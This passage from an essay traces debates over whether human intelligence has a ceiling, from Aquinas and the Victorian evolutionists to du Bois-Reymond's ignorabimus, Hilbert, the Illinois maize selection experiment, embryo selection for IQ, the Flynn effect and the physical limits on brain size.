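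Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who did most to join Aristotle to Christianity, accepted this openness but restricted it. He held that people in this life think with the help of images from the senses, so they know purely spiritual things only indirectly. He also believed that angels have minds above the human and understand more through fewer ideas, much as a quick student sees at once what a slow one needs explained case by case. The Aristotelian tradition therefore allowed for an intellect superior to ours long before anyone proposed to build one.

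Mivart belongs among those who see no fixed ceiling on human capacity, though his reasons are more moral than intellectual. He writes of the "infinite future" that free will opens to human beings, and says that if people were merely intelligent, they would be only one more division of the visible universe. He also says that if ants really reasoned, they would rank with people as rational animals, since he classifies minds by what they can do rather than by anatomy.

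Wallace believed that the highest human faculties make possible "almost indefinite advancement", and he described people as spiritual beings capable of indefinite perfectibility, a term Rousseau and Condorcet had used. But he reversed the argument from development, holding that the part of the mind that can keep advancing did not come from animals.

Darwin and Huxley, who argued hardest for a difference of degree, were less hopeful about what people could find out. Darwin wrote that asking how mental powers first arose in the lowest organisms was as hopeless as asking how life began, and he left both problems to the distant future, "if they are ever to be solved by man". Huxley wrote that he never hoped to know how the movement of molecules in the brain gives rise to consciousness. He said the same about how one moving ball passes its motion to another, and thought that science could only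 reduce the number of such mysteries. This limit need not be specific to humans, since explanations have to stop somewhere and a far cleverer mind might also have to accept some facts without explaining them.

Whether human reason differs in kind from animal minds is therefore a separate question from whether it has a ceiling. The first question compares people with less intelligent animals, and neither answer to it determines what greater intelligence is possible.

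### Adler's conversing machine

The American philosopher Mortimer Adler, who drew heavily on Aristotle and Aquinas, returned to the dispute in *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967). He divided differences of kind into superficial and radical ones. A superficial difference of kind appears when something that varies by degrees crosses a threshold. For example, three rods whose ends lie a millimetre apart do not form a triangle until a slight push joins them. A radical difference requires some factor that one thing has and the other lacks altogether.

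In the Victorian quarrel, Darwin could have been right that the brain changed by small steps and Mivart right that animals cannot reason at all, provided that reason appears only above some level of complexity. Adler thought it clear that people differ from animals in kind, because only people use language to make statements. He saw it as an open question whether a better brain was enough to explain this difference, but believed it was not. He argued that a concept such as "triangle" covers every possible triangle, whereas anything physical, including a brain state, is one particular thing. He concluded that conceptual thought requires both the brain and something immaterial.

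Adler also accepted conversation by machines as a test of his view. René Descartes had claimed in 1637 that no machine could arrange words to give a sensible answer to whatever people said to it, and Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 to judge machines by their conversation. If a machine could converse as people do, Adler said, then a purely physical thing could do what he thought required an immaterial intellect, and the difference between people and animals would turn out to be superficial.

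Computer programs now converse on almost any subject, which by Adler's test is strong evidence against a radical difference. Someone defending the difference might say that the programs learned from an immense amount of human writing, and so repeat the results of conceptual thought without thinking conceptually themselves. That resembles Mivart's answer about the monkeys and the wasp, and it may be right. But a defender who says this can no longer use conversation as the test, and must say what a machine without concepts could not do.

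The outcome matters more directly for superintelligence than the old comparison with apes does. If human thought needs an immaterial intellect, machines face a ceiling below the human level, at least in conceptual thinking, however fast they run. If it needs only enough of the right organisation, machines can have it too, and there could be a further threshold that human brains have never crossed.

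## Du Bois-Reymond and Haeckel on what science can never know, 1872–1930

Huxley never hoped to know how moving molecules in the brain give rise to consciousness, but he did not try to prove that nobody ever could. Emil du Bois-Reymond, a Berlin physiologist famous for his work on the electricity of nerves, did try. In 1872 he told a congress of German scientists and physicians in Leipzig that science will never explain what matter and force are, or how consciousness arises. He said that a scientist facing an ordinary puzzle can admit *ignoramus*, "we do not know", and still expect an answer one day, but must say *ignorabimus*, "we will not know", about these two.

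Du Bois-Reymond was an atheist and one of Darwin's first supporters in Germany, though some critics took him for an ally of the churches. He thought natural selection had gradually produced the mind. He and his main opponent, Ernst Haeckel, therefore agreed that the mind had developed from animal beginnings, but disagreed about what follows from that.

### A mind that could calculate everything

Du Bois-Reymond starts from the best possible knowledge of nature. In *Ignoramos et ignorabimus*, a set of English extracts from the lecture, he calls it "astronomical knowledge", because astronomers could already calculate a planet's position at any past or future date. To get it, a scientist needs the positions of all the parts of a system at three moments very close together. The three positions give two movements, and the scientist can calculate the force from the difference between them. For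 example, a stone that falls 5 metres in one second and 15 metres in the next is speeding up by 10 metres per second every second. If the same force keeps acting, it will fall 25 metres in the third second.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had imagined a mind that knows every force in nature and the position of everything, and can calculate the universe's entire past and future from them with certainty. Du Bois-Reymond found the same idea in the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who wrote in 1697 that a person might build a machine that could move about a city for a while and turn at the right street corners. Leibniz thought a far more perfect, though still finite, mind could allow for many more obstacles, and could even build a body that imitated human actions.

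Du Bois-Reymond says people will always be very far from knowing nature as well as the mind Laplace imagined, but he holds that this mind differs from ours only in degree. It does what astronomers do, with complete data and unlimited power to calculate. He therefore uses it as a test. If even this mind could not understand something, then more data, time or cleverness of the same sort will not help people understand it either.

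Malthus had argued only that improvement can have a limit even if nobody can say where it is. Du Bois-Reymond claimed to know exactly where two limits are, and that no improvement of the mind would move them.

### Matter and consciousness

The first limit concerns matter and force. Laplace's mind would know how every atom moves, but not what an atom is. If atoms take up space, it seems possible to divide them, so they are not the basic parts of matter. If they are points that take up no space, it is hard to see what exerts the force. Physicists have since found that atoms have parts, but the same question arises for the electron, which current theory treats as having no size. The theory gives the electron's mass, charge and behaviour, and philosophers still dispute whether there is anything more to know about what it is.

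Du Bois-Reymond's second limit was consciousness, even in its simplest form. He thought Mozart's composing was no harder to explain than the first pleasure or pain any creature felt, just as a great feat of strength is no more mysterious than the twitch of one muscle. If Laplace's mind studied a man with toothache, it could follow every atom of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen in his nerves and brain, and predict his groan and his visit to the dentist. But it would find only matter in motion, which would not explain why he felt pain. It could fully understand the man in dreamless sleep, but not once even a faint image appeared in a dream.

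One of du Bois-Reymond's reasons comes from the conservation of energy, which physicists had established in the 1840s. The energy of a physical cause passes completely into its physical effects, so none is left to produce a feeling. This argument does not count against the view that a pain is itself a certain motion in the brain, because the motion would not then have to produce a separate feeling.

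His other reason is that he finds it inconceivable that atoms, which are indifferent to where they are and how they move, could feel anything when they act together. People have often failed to conceive of things that turned out to be true, but he is also pointing out that a good explanation shows why its result has to follow. Anyone who understands a clock's wheels and springs can see that it has to strike at one o'clock, but Du Bois-Reymond sees no reason why a feeling would have to follow from the positions and speeds of atoms.

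Neither limit restricts how clever a mind can be, since even Laplace's mind is subject to both, and neither prevents anyone from building a mind. Du Bois-Reymond imagines assembling, atom by atom, a copy of Julius Caesar as he stood at the Rubicon. He thinks the copy would have Caesar's memories, ambitions and abilities, but that its maker would still not understand how the atoms produced them. If he is right, people could one day build a conscious mind better than their own without knowing why it was conscious.

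In 1880 Du Bois-Reymond expanded the two limits into a list of seven riddles. He thought three were permanently insoluble: the nature of matter and force, the origin of motion, and the origin of simple sensations. He believed science could in principle explain three others: the origin of life, the apparent purpose in nature, and rational thought together with language. He considered the seventh, free will, a riddle only for people unwilling to deny that they have it. His limits therefore don't support a ceiling on reasoning itself, which he expected science to explain once it could take sensation for granted.

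### Haeckel's reply

Haeckel, a zoologist at Jena, first attacked the lecture in 1874, in the preface to *The Evolution of Man*. The German government was then in open conflict with the Catholic Church, and Haeckel called the history of evolution "the heavy artillery in the struggle for truth". He placed du Bois-Reymond on the Vatican's side, although du Bois-Reymond had never supported the Church.

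Haeckel argued the matter at more length in *Freedom in Science and Teaching*, which appeared in English in 1879 with a preface by Huxley. In its seventh chapter, he objects that du Bois-Reymond has dismissed, with a single word, science's power to develop. He argues that almost every great problem looks insoluble until someone finds a way to approach it. His example is the origin of species, which biologists had thought beyond explanation. Many still thought so after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck published his theory of descent in 1809, but Darwin solved the problem fifty years later. Haeckel concludes that nobody may say the human mind will never solve a particular scientific problem, even in the remotest future.

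Haeckel then argues that the two limits are one, because consciousness is a special case of the connection between matter and force. On this view, anyone who understood why matter must exert force could also explain why certain cells must be conscious. Du Bois-Reymond had already granted that this was the simplest hypothesis, and had said only that nobody could settle it. Haeckel doesn't solve the riddle that remains.

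Haeckel relies most on how consciousness develops. He thinks newborn babies have none and acquire it slowly. People learn to walk, swim or sing with conscious effort and later do so without thinking, but the action becomes conscious again when they miss a stair or hit a wrong note. He also finds a long, unbroken series of steps from unconscious to conscious life among animals. He infers that consciousness is a mechanical activity of cells, which physics and chemistry can in principle explain.

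Du Bois-Reymond could accept nearly all of this, since he agreed that the mind developed gradually and depended on the brain. He asked how the first sensation, however faint, could come from matter that felt nothing, and a long series of later steps does not answer that question. Haeckel avoids it by denying that sensation began with the nervous system. He holds that every living cell has a soul, meaning that it can sense and move, including the cells of plants such as the mimosa, whose leaves fold when touched.

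If every cell feels a little, we still have to explain how these small feelings combine into one large one. Du Bois-Reymond had raised this problem in the lecture, saying that even if each atom were conscious, that would not explain a person's single consciousness. The American psychologist William James later gave an example. If twelve people each hear one word of a twelve-word sentence, nobody hears the whole sentence, however closely they stand together.

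In his preface, Huxley defended Haeckel's freedom to teach but not this theory, which he said was not a necessary part of the doctrine of evolution. He also praised thinkers who warn people away from limits set by "the very conditions of thought". Haeckel still claimed in *The Riddle of the Universe* (1899), which sold very widely, that his own philosophy and the theory of evolution had disposed of all seven riddles.

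### The argument from development in three premises

Haeckel's confidence about the remotest future rests on an argument from development. To conclude that the human mind has no fixed limit, he needs three premises:

1. People have passed limits on knowledge that earlier thinkers considered permanent.
2. The cause that raised the mind from its animal beginnings is still at work.
3. Nothing else will stop the mind from rising further.

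He argues for the first, and largely takes the other two for granted.

The first premise is true, and the origin of species is a good example. But other limits have become firmer as knowledge grew. Inventors tried for centuries to build a machine that would run forever without fuel, and the conservation of energy explained why they could not. Geometers had tried since antiquity to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, and in 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved it impossible. A list of problems that people wrongly thought insoluble leaves out cases like these.

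We can tell which group a problem belongs to by asking why people think it is insoluble. Before Darwin, people despaired of explaining species mostly because they had no good explanation, which is weak evidence that a problem is insoluble. Du Bois-Reymond, however, gave an argument about what can be explained physically. Haeckel's history is a fair reply to the part of that argument that relies on what du Bois-Reymond could not conceive, but not to the rest.

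The second premise conflates growth in attainment with growth in capacity. Teaching and scaffolding still raise attainment, which Condorcet had already argued could grow indefinitely with the same brain. The change from an ape-like mind to a human one was a change in capacity, and it required a different brain. The progress of science is therefore evidence that attainment is still growing, but not that capacity is.

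Haeckel treated the growth of knowledge and the growth of capacity as one because he believed that experience could pass into heredity. He claims in the same chapter that ideas which now seem innate began as things our ancestors learned. If that were so, study would slowly improve the brain, and the growth of knowledge would increase capacity. Like Condorcet's similar conjecture, this depends on a kind of inheritance that biologists have since rejected.

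That leaves natural selection, which makes brains better only if better thinkers leave more surviving children. That advantage must also outweigh the burden of a large brain, which makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about a fifth of the energy the body needs at rest. Better hunting or talking may once have helped enough to do so, but being able to explain consciousness has probably never led anyone to have more children. Selection still acts on people today, but nothing guarantees that it favours deeper thinkers or will do so for long enough to matter.

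The human fossils known in 1879 all came from the latest geological period, and none clearly approached an ape-like form. In his preface, Huxley answered that horses had also hardly changed during that period, yet had changed enormously in the one before, so a lack of recent change does not disprove earlier evolution. He used the example to defend evolution, but it also shows that a line of animals can change greatly and then stay much the same for a very long time. Fossils found since then show that human brains did grow during the period Huxley discussed, though people living 100,000 years ago already had brains about as large as ours.

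The Irish physicist John Tyndall had suggested more directly that a better brain might remove the limit. In an address of 1868, he said that people lack the intellectual organ needed to pass from the physics of the brain to consciousness, and apparently lack even a rudiment of one. He did not rule out that evolution might later produce new intellectual organs. But if he was right that no rudiment exists, natural selection has nothing to start from, because it modifies what is already present and useful, as it made wings out of forelimbs.

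The third premise is the hardest to support, because an organ can improve for a long time and still have a limit. Du Bois-Reymond remarks that light, as something seen, began when the red eye-spot of some tiny creature first distinguished brightness from darkness. From such beginnings evolution produced the eagle's eye. But the wavelength of light limits how fine a detail an eye of a given size can make out, and selection cannot change that wavelength. There is no sign of this limit in the eye's history, and people discovered it by studying light.

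Du Bois-Reymond had named something he thought would stop the mind in a similar way. The two men agreed on how far the mind had come, so Haeckel cannot show that nothing will stop it just by describing that progress. His first premise supports the modest conclusion that people should not mistake present ignorance for permanent ignorance. To conclude that the mind has no fixed limit, he also needs the other two premises, and he gives little reason to believe either.

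### Whether a better mind would meet the same limits

Haeckel doesn't discuss Laplace's mind when he responds to the lecture, although the rest of du Bois-Reymond's case depends on it. If the development Haeckel describes continued until people could calculate the path of every atom, they would have only the knowledge du Bois-Reymond already allows for, and he says both limits would remain. Answering him requires showing either that Laplace's mind could explain consciousness or that some other mind could do what Laplace's cannot.

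Haeckel comes closest to the first answer when he says that asking how matter can think makes about as much sense as asking how matter strikes the hours. He presumably means that thinking is something brains do, just as striking is something clocks do, with no separate mystery to explain. But someone who knows the wheels and springs can see why the clock strikes. The dispute is about whether knowledge of a brain would explain its feelings in the same way, so the comparison assumes what Haeckel has to prove.

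The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald and the physiologist William Preyer had a better objection, which supports the second answer. They complained that du Bois-Reymond had tied science to the mechanics of atoms, and so had left out discoveries that might change what counts as an explanation. Laplace's mind has perfect data but never forms new ideas. Nineteenth-century physicists tried hard to explain electricity and magnetism as movements in an invisible mechanical substance, the ether, but eventually gave up and accepted electric and magnetic fields as basic parts of nature. A physicist who insisted on the ether would have kept failing even if he could calculate a million times faster. Quantum mechanics has since further weakened Laplace's picture. On the usual interpretation, a particle does not have an exact position and an exact speed at the same time, so the data that his mind was supposed to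 start from do not exist.

Laplace's mind is therefore not the best possible knower, and du Bois-Reymond's test shows less than he thought. It shows that more data and calculation would not be enough, but it leaves open whether a new concept would help. A mind that had such a concept might look to us like a mind of a different kind.

A defender of du Bois-Reymond can reply that new physics will not help, because all physics, whether of atoms, fields or quantum states, describes how things are arranged and how the arrangement changes. From such facts one can derive only more facts of the same sort. The philosopher David Chalmers has made this argument in recent decades. If it is sound, no mind, human or otherwise, could explain consciousness by physics, though a mind might still explain it by other means. If not, some mind might find the missing concept, but Colin McGinn has argued that a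 human brain could not form it.

### Nägeli and Hilbert

The Swiss botanist Carl von Nägeli took a middle position in 1877, at the same Munich congress where Haeckel clashed with the pathologist Rudolf Virchow over the teaching of evolution. Joseph Dietzgen, a socialist philosopher unsympathetic to both professors, reported Nägeli's argument the next year. Du Bois-Reymond had defined knowledge of nature as the reduction of events to the mechanics of simple, indivisible atoms, and had then argued that such atoms cannot exist. Nägeli objected that by this definition nobody knows anything about nature, so du Bois-Reymond had not shown where scientific knowledge ends.

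He thought people do have real knowledge, but only of what reaches them through the senses, which is always finite. They can measure and compare such things without end, but they cannot know anything infinite or eternal. He also thought something like sensation belongs to matter in general, so he faced the same difficulty as Haeckel in explaining how small feelings combine. He concluded that we know and shall know, provided we are content with human knowledge.

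Nägeli's limit comes partly from the human body, since a creature with other senses would start from other evidence. Instruments can make up for much of what our senses miss. People cannot feel the earth's magnetic field, but they can see a compass needle turn. But his claim that we cannot know the infinite would apply to any mind that learns by observing one finite thing after another.

David Hilbert, the leading German mathematician of his time, rejected the *ignorabimus*, at first only for mathematics. In Paris in 1900 he told an international congress of mathematicians that "in mathematics there is no *ignorabimus*". He believed that people could settle every definite mathematical problem by thought alone, either by solving it or by proving that it has no solution. By this standard, Lindemann had settled the problem of squaring the circle by proving it impossible.

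In 1930 Hilbert extended the claim to natural science in a speech in Königsberg to the same society that du Bois-Reymond had addressed in 1872. He ended with the words "We must know, we will know". One of his examples was the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who had written in the 1830s that people would never learn what the stars are made of. About twenty-five years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each chemical element produces its own pattern of lines in the spectrum of light, which allowed astronomers to identify the elements in a star. Hilbert thought Comte had failed to find an insoluble problem because there are none.

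This repeats Haeckel's first premise with a better example, but it has the same weakness. Comte assumed that evidence about the stars could not reach the earth, although it was already arriving every night. Du Bois-Reymond, by contrast, claimed that even complete physical evidence would not explain consciousness, so a discovery like Kirchhoff and Bunsen's would not refute him.

Hilbert's confidence had a firmer basis in mathematics, where people can prove their claims without evidence from distant places. He was still too hopeful, since within a few years Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing had shown that no single set of rules can settle every mathematical question. Even if every problem had a solution, it would not follow that a human could find it. Hilbert said "we" in both speeches, but gave no argument that people can solve every solvable problem.

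## How far human ability can be raised, from 1896 to the present

In his argument from development, Haeckel assumed that nothing would stop the mind from improving, which he had no way to test. Plant breeders could check a similar assumption on a simpler trait. In 1896 Cyril Hopkins, a chemist at the University of Illinois, began selecting maize for the oil in its kernels, and his successors continued the selection for more than a century.

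Nobody has selectively bred people for intellect, though some wanted to. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for his plan to improve people by breeding. Governments that later took up the idea forcibly sterilised hundreds of thousands of people, and Nazi Germany murdered disabled people on a large scale. Evidence about how much better human brains could get has to come instead from crops and livestock, genetic studies, test scores and the physics of nerve cells.

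### The breeder's equation

Breeders predict the effect of selection with a short formula:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is how far the chosen parents exceed the average of their generation, and the response is how far their offspring exceed that same average. Heritability, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences parents reliably pass on.

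*From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) reports that in the first nine generations of selecting Illinois maize for high oil, heritability was 0.50 and oil content rose by 2.2 grams per kilogram of grain in each generation. Suppose a crop averages 47 grams and the breeder sows seed only from ears that average 51.4. Half of that 4.4-gram difference, called the selection differential, passes to the offspring, so the next crop averages 49.2. The rest of the parents' advantage came from factors such as better soil, which their seeds do not inherit.

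*Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* (Hill, 2010) explains that heritability belongs to a particular population in a particular environment. If every plant grew in identical soil, less of the variation would come from the soil, and heritability would rise although no gene had changed. Strictly, the equation also predicts only the first generation, because selection makes some gene variants more common, which changes how much variation remains for the next generation. Kernels in the line that Hopkins selected for low oil at first lost 2.1 grams of oil per kilogram in each generation. At that rate they would have had no oil after 23 generations, but they still had some after 60.

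### A century of selection in maize

Hopkins bred four lines from one maize variety, Burr's White, selecting for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. Each season the researchers analysed a sample of ears from every line, 120 at first and later 60, and kept seed from the most extreme fifth. They brought in no new plants. The oil figures below come from *Illinois chemical strains*, a report by the experimenters, and from Leng (1961), *Predicted and Actual Responses During Long-Term Selection for Chemical Composition in Maize*. The figure in the last row comes from *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*.

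| Generations of selection | High-oil line (% oil) | Low-oil line (% oil) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 6.5 | 3.0 |
| 40 | 12.0 | 1.3 |
| About 60 | 14.8 | 0.8 |
| About 100 | 20 | 1 |

The high line ended with about four times as much oil as the maize it came from, far more than any unselected maize has. Selection could raise oil this far because many genes each affect it slightly. Dudley reports an estimate that 54 genetic differences separated the high and low lines, and that the high-oil variant of each typically made up about a quarter of the copies in the original maize. A plant carries two copies of each gene, so its chance of having at least one high-oil copy of a given gene was 1 − 0.75², or about 0.44. Its chance of having at least one for all 54 was 0.44⁵⁴, less than one in a billion billion. No field could have contained such a plant by luck, but selection could gradually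 produce one by making each variant more common.

As with oil content in maize, a great many gene variants influence human intelligence, and most have tiny effects. Nobody alive has close to all the favourable ones, so the most able person so far is very unlikely to have reached the highest ability that human genes allow.

However, extra oil only has to be stored in the kernel, while a brain has to function, so variants that each help a little in an ordinary brain might help less, or do harm, when thousands of them occur together. Livestock breeders have had this kind of trouble with simpler traits. Hill reports in *Estimation, effectiveness and opportunities of long term genetic improvement in animals* that the average milk yield of American Holstein cows doubled in almost fifty years, with about half the increase due to breeding, while fertility fell by roughly 1% a year. Breeders can sometimes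 undo such damage. For example, fast-growing chickens developed bad legs, but their legs improved once breeders selected for good legs as well.

### Where the maize stopped

The low-oil line made no further progress after generation 76. Oil content can't fall below zero, and a seed needs some reserves to sprout. Stephen Moose, who leads the experiment, said in ProAg's *Low-oil Corn Finds New Market in Beer* that the low-oil and low-protein lines ended because their seeds eventually could not sprout. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* instead attributes the end of progress in low oil to measurement difficulties. Both explanations could be true, since a breeder can't choose between two nearly oil-free ears without being able to measure the difference.

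The high-oil line was still improving in 2005, after 106 generations. Moose later said that the researchers stopped growing it once it was clear that it would not improve further. This comes from a single report in the farming press, but if it is right, even a line that had improved for a century had a limit. In the later generations, oil displaced other things the kernel needs, rising from about 16% to 22% of the kernel while starch fell from about 44% to 34%.

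A line can also stop responding to selection before its genetic variation runs out. After 48 generations, the researchers took some plants from each line and began selecting in the opposite direction. Their descendants changed in the new direction, so the lines still had genetic variation that selection could act on.

People who knew the experiment well predicted its results poorly. Leng compared three sets of published forecasts with what happened next. After ten generations, one researcher expected all four lines to level off soon, and was wrong about three of them. After fifty, another group was wrong about all four. They expected no further gain in the high-protein line because it had not improved for twelve generations, but it gained more than three percentage points over the next ten. The breeder's equation did little better, as only five of the 24 ten-generation forecasts Leng made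 with it were reasonably accurate.

Nitrogen fertiliser may explain part of the high-protein line's recovery. The researchers began adding it in generation 53, and Dudley reports that the gain per generation then rose from 1.4 to 2.6 grams per kilogram. Plants need nitrogen to make protein, so poor soil could have hidden the effect of good genes, and the earlier pause could have been mistaken for the limit of what maize could do. Poor schooling or childhood illness could hide human ability in the same way.

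Leng made his best forecasts by considering the kernel's structure. Most of the oil is in the germ, the part that grows into a new plant, so he separated the size of the germ from the proportion of oil in it. In the high line, selection had mainly made the germ bigger. In the low line, the germ had stayed about the same size but lost most of its oil. He projected germ size and oil proportion separately from generation 40 and got 14.9% oil for the high line at generation 60. The actual figure was 14.8%, while the breeder's equation gave 17.2%. Malthus had judged his carnations in much the same way, by considering what their stalks could hold up.

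### Choosing among embryos

*Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimated how much parents could raise their child's IQ by testing several embryos during fertility treatment and implanting the one with the best genetic score. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

Their estimates assume that the score captures genetic variants responsible for half the variation in adult intelligence, which they treated as an upper limit. Embryos from the same parents have only about half as much of that genetic variation among them as unrelated people do. Variation means the square of the standard deviation, so the calculation starts with 15², or 225. Halving it twice gives 56.25, and the square root of that is 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above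 the mean of the batch, so the gain is 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points.

| Selection | Greatest average gain (IQ points) |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, for 5 generations | Less than 65 |
| Best of 10, for 10 generations | Less than 130 |

Larger batches of embryos bring diminishing returns, because very high scores are rare. Repeated selection can go much further, as it did in maize, because each generation shuffles the chosen variants into new combinations. Shulman and Bostrom thought embryo selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over the next fifty years. They expected much larger effects if scientists could grow eggs and sperm from stem cells. A laboratory could then turn cells from the best embryo into eggs or sperm and produce another generation without waiting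 for a child to grow up. Biologists have already bred mice from eggs and sperm made from stem cells.

Real genetic scores are much less accurate than the table assumes. The gain is proportional to the correlation between the score and measured intelligence, which is the square root of the share of variation the score explains. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, estimated that common variants could explain a third or more of the variation, which lowered the greatest gain from ten embryos to 9 points, even with a perfected score. In a review published at the end of 2024, Oxley, Wilding and von Stumm pooled studies of existing scores and found an average correlation of about 0.25. Such a score explains about 6% of the variation, and using it to choose the best of ten embryos would gain about 4 points.

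In 2025 Herasight, a company that sells embryo testing, claimed a correlation of roughly 0.4, which would give a gain of about 6.5 points. The company has a commercial interest in the result, so independent checks matter more than usual. Even a correct figure may not apply to every family. Some of a score's apparent accuracy can come from differences between homes, because parents who pass on favourable variants may also provide more books and better schools. Embryos from the same parents would share a home, so this part of the accuracy does not help parents choose between them. Scores also tend to predict less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original studies' participants, who were mostly European.

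The largest numbers in the table are also hard to interpret because an IQ is a rank expressed as a number. A person with an IQ of 145 does better than about 739 people out of 740. A gain of 130 points would take an average family to an IQ of 230. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about eight people now alive would be above 190, and probably nobody who has ever lived would have reached 230. There is no one to compare such a person with, and the score does not describe what they could do.

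For the same reason, IQ scores cannot reveal an absolute ceiling. They rank people against one another, much as the finishing order of a marathon ranks runners without recording their times. If everyone became twice as good at solving problems overnight, test publishers would recalculate their norms and the average would again be 100. If the best reasoners alive had already reached the limit of human ability, the scores would look just as they do now. An IQ of 140 also does not represent twice as much intelligence as an IQ of 70, because the scale has no true zero. Oil content does have a true zero, so the Illinois researchers could say how much their maize had changed.

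### The rise in test scores

Test publishers periodically recalculate their norms, which hid a large rise in IQ scores now called the Flynn effect. James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, studied people who had taken both an old and a new version of a test. They usually scored higher on the old one because it compared them with an earlier, lower-scoring generation. In 1984 he reported that Americans had gained nearly 14 points between 1932 and 1978. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek later combined results from 31 countries and found an average rise of nearly 3 points a decade between 1909 and 2013.

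Test scores rose too fast for genetic change to explain. A gain of 3 points a decade is 9 points in a 30-year generation. With a heritability of 0.5, the breeder's equation requires parents to average 18 points above the average for their generation, which would mean that only about the top 28% of people had children. Nothing like that happened, so schooling, nutrition, health, smaller families or more practice with tests must have raised the scores.

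In some countries, scores later fell. In 2018, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg studied scores on the tests that Norway gives young men before military service. Average scores rose for men born from 1962 to the mid-1970s and fell for those born later, up to 1991. The researchers found the same rise and fall when they compared brothers. The fall therefore can't be explained mainly by immigration or by less able parents having more children, since either would change the mix of families without making younger brothers do worse than older ones. Something in the way the later-born men grew up or took the test must have changed, though the study did not identify what. The fall is also poor evidence of a ceiling, because men born in the mid-1970s had already scored higher.

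Psychologists disagree about whether people became more intelligent or only better at certain kinds of question. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists explain this by a general ability that all the tests depend on. If that ability had risen, scores on different tests should have risen in a matching pattern. But people gained a great deal on abstract puzzles and much less on vocabulary and arithmetic. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues found in 2004 that the tests did not measure quite the same abilities in different generations, so higher scores need not mean an equal rise in general ability. However, better food and less childhood disease made people taller over the same period and could well have helped their brains too.

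Flynn thought that people had learned to think in a more scientific way. He suggested that a person in 1900, asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals. The first answer shows a good grasp of what dogs are for, but it doesn't sort the world into abstract classes, as schools now teach children to do. Flynn also pointed out that it would be strange to take the gains at face value, because at 3 points a decade, an average person of a century ago would score about 70 today, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability. Yet such people ran farms and businesses and followed the rules of complicated games.

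If Flynn was right, the rise in IQ scores was mostly a rise in attainment, not capacity. People with the same kind of brain did much better on abstract problems once they learned new habits of thought, much as Condorcet had expected. People in 1900 were therefore performing well below their capacity on such problems, and people today may be too. But the rise doesn't show how far that capacity extends.

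### The costs of a bigger brain

Physics offers more direct evidence of what could limit a brain. Adding nerve cells is the obvious way to improve one, but the cells have to communicate, and Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* reports that communication already takes four-fifths of the energy the human cortex uses. Signals travel along thin fibres called axons and have further to go in a bigger brain. They take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's.

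Doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses but makes its signals only about 40% faster. Suppose a brain became twice as long, wide and high. To keep the delays the same, signals would have to travel twice as fast, which would take axons about four times as wide. Each axon would be twice as long and have 16 times the cross-section, so it would fill 32 times as much space. The brain would have only eight times its former volume, so the axons would not all fit.

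In larger species, axons are somewhat thicker, signals arrive somewhat later, and each neuron connects directly to a smaller share of the others. Despite these compromises, wiring takes up a larger part of the brain. This may be one reason a cow is no cleverer than a mouse, although its brain is more than 100 times as large.

Smaller parts would save space and shorten the distances, but they are less reliable. A nerve cell fires when gates in its membrane, called ion channels, let electrically charged atoms through. Heat makes these gates open and shut at random. When there are many gates, a few accidental openings make no difference, but a very thin axon has so few that a single one can set off a false signal. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues calculated that axons become unusably noisy at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres, several hundred times thinner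 than a human hair. The brain's thinnest axons are already close to this width and probably misfire about six times a second. If they were slightly thinner, they would misfire more than 100 times a second.

Evolution has got around some of these obstacles before. When brain mass doubles from one rodent species to another, the number of nerve cells rises by only about 60%, because the cells get bigger. In primates most of the cells stay small, so doubling the mass roughly doubles their number. The human brain has 86 billion nerve cells and weighs 1.4 kilograms. A brain built like a rodent's would have to weigh 45 kilograms to hold as many. Someone who knew only rodents could have correctly calculated that no animal our size could carry such a brain, but would have missed the possibility of packing the cells differently.

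Food was another obstacle to a much larger brain. Great apes spend up to eight hours a day looking for food, and could hardly find enough to support one. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that our ancestors could feed a larger brain only because cooking let them get more energy from the same food. If she is right, a tool raised the limit on brain size as well as helping people use their brains.

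These examples do not mean that evolution can always find another way, because it has to modify brains that already work, and every intermediate stage has to survive. The biologist Gerhard Roth points out that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals all have the same basic circuit arrangement for tasks such as vision and navigation. Scientific American takes this as a possible sign that little room for improvement remains, but it may show only that the arrangement is good enough and hard to replace. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, an earlier version of the same article, Laughlin doubts that brains face a hard limit like the speed of light. He expects diminishing returns, with each improvement requiring more resources than the last.

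Computers face similar trade-offs, since very small transistors are unreliable and wiring uses energy. But the brain's particular limits come from salty water, fatty membranes and a body that has to find its own food. A signal in a fast nerve fibre travels about 100 metres a second, so it takes a thousandth of a second to cover 10 centimetres. Light in a glass fibre crosses a 100-metre hall in half a millionth of a second, so a computer could fill the hall and still have much shorter delays than a brain. A computer can also draw its power from a power station, its size isn't limited by childbirth, and its designers can discard a bad layout and start again.

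Even in people, physical constraints mainly limit speed, memory and reliability. Showing that an idea is permanently beyond people would require evidence about which concepts a human brain can form, and adding up the brain's cells and wiring does not provide that evidence.

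## Chomsky, McGinn and their critics on thoughts closed to humans, from 1975

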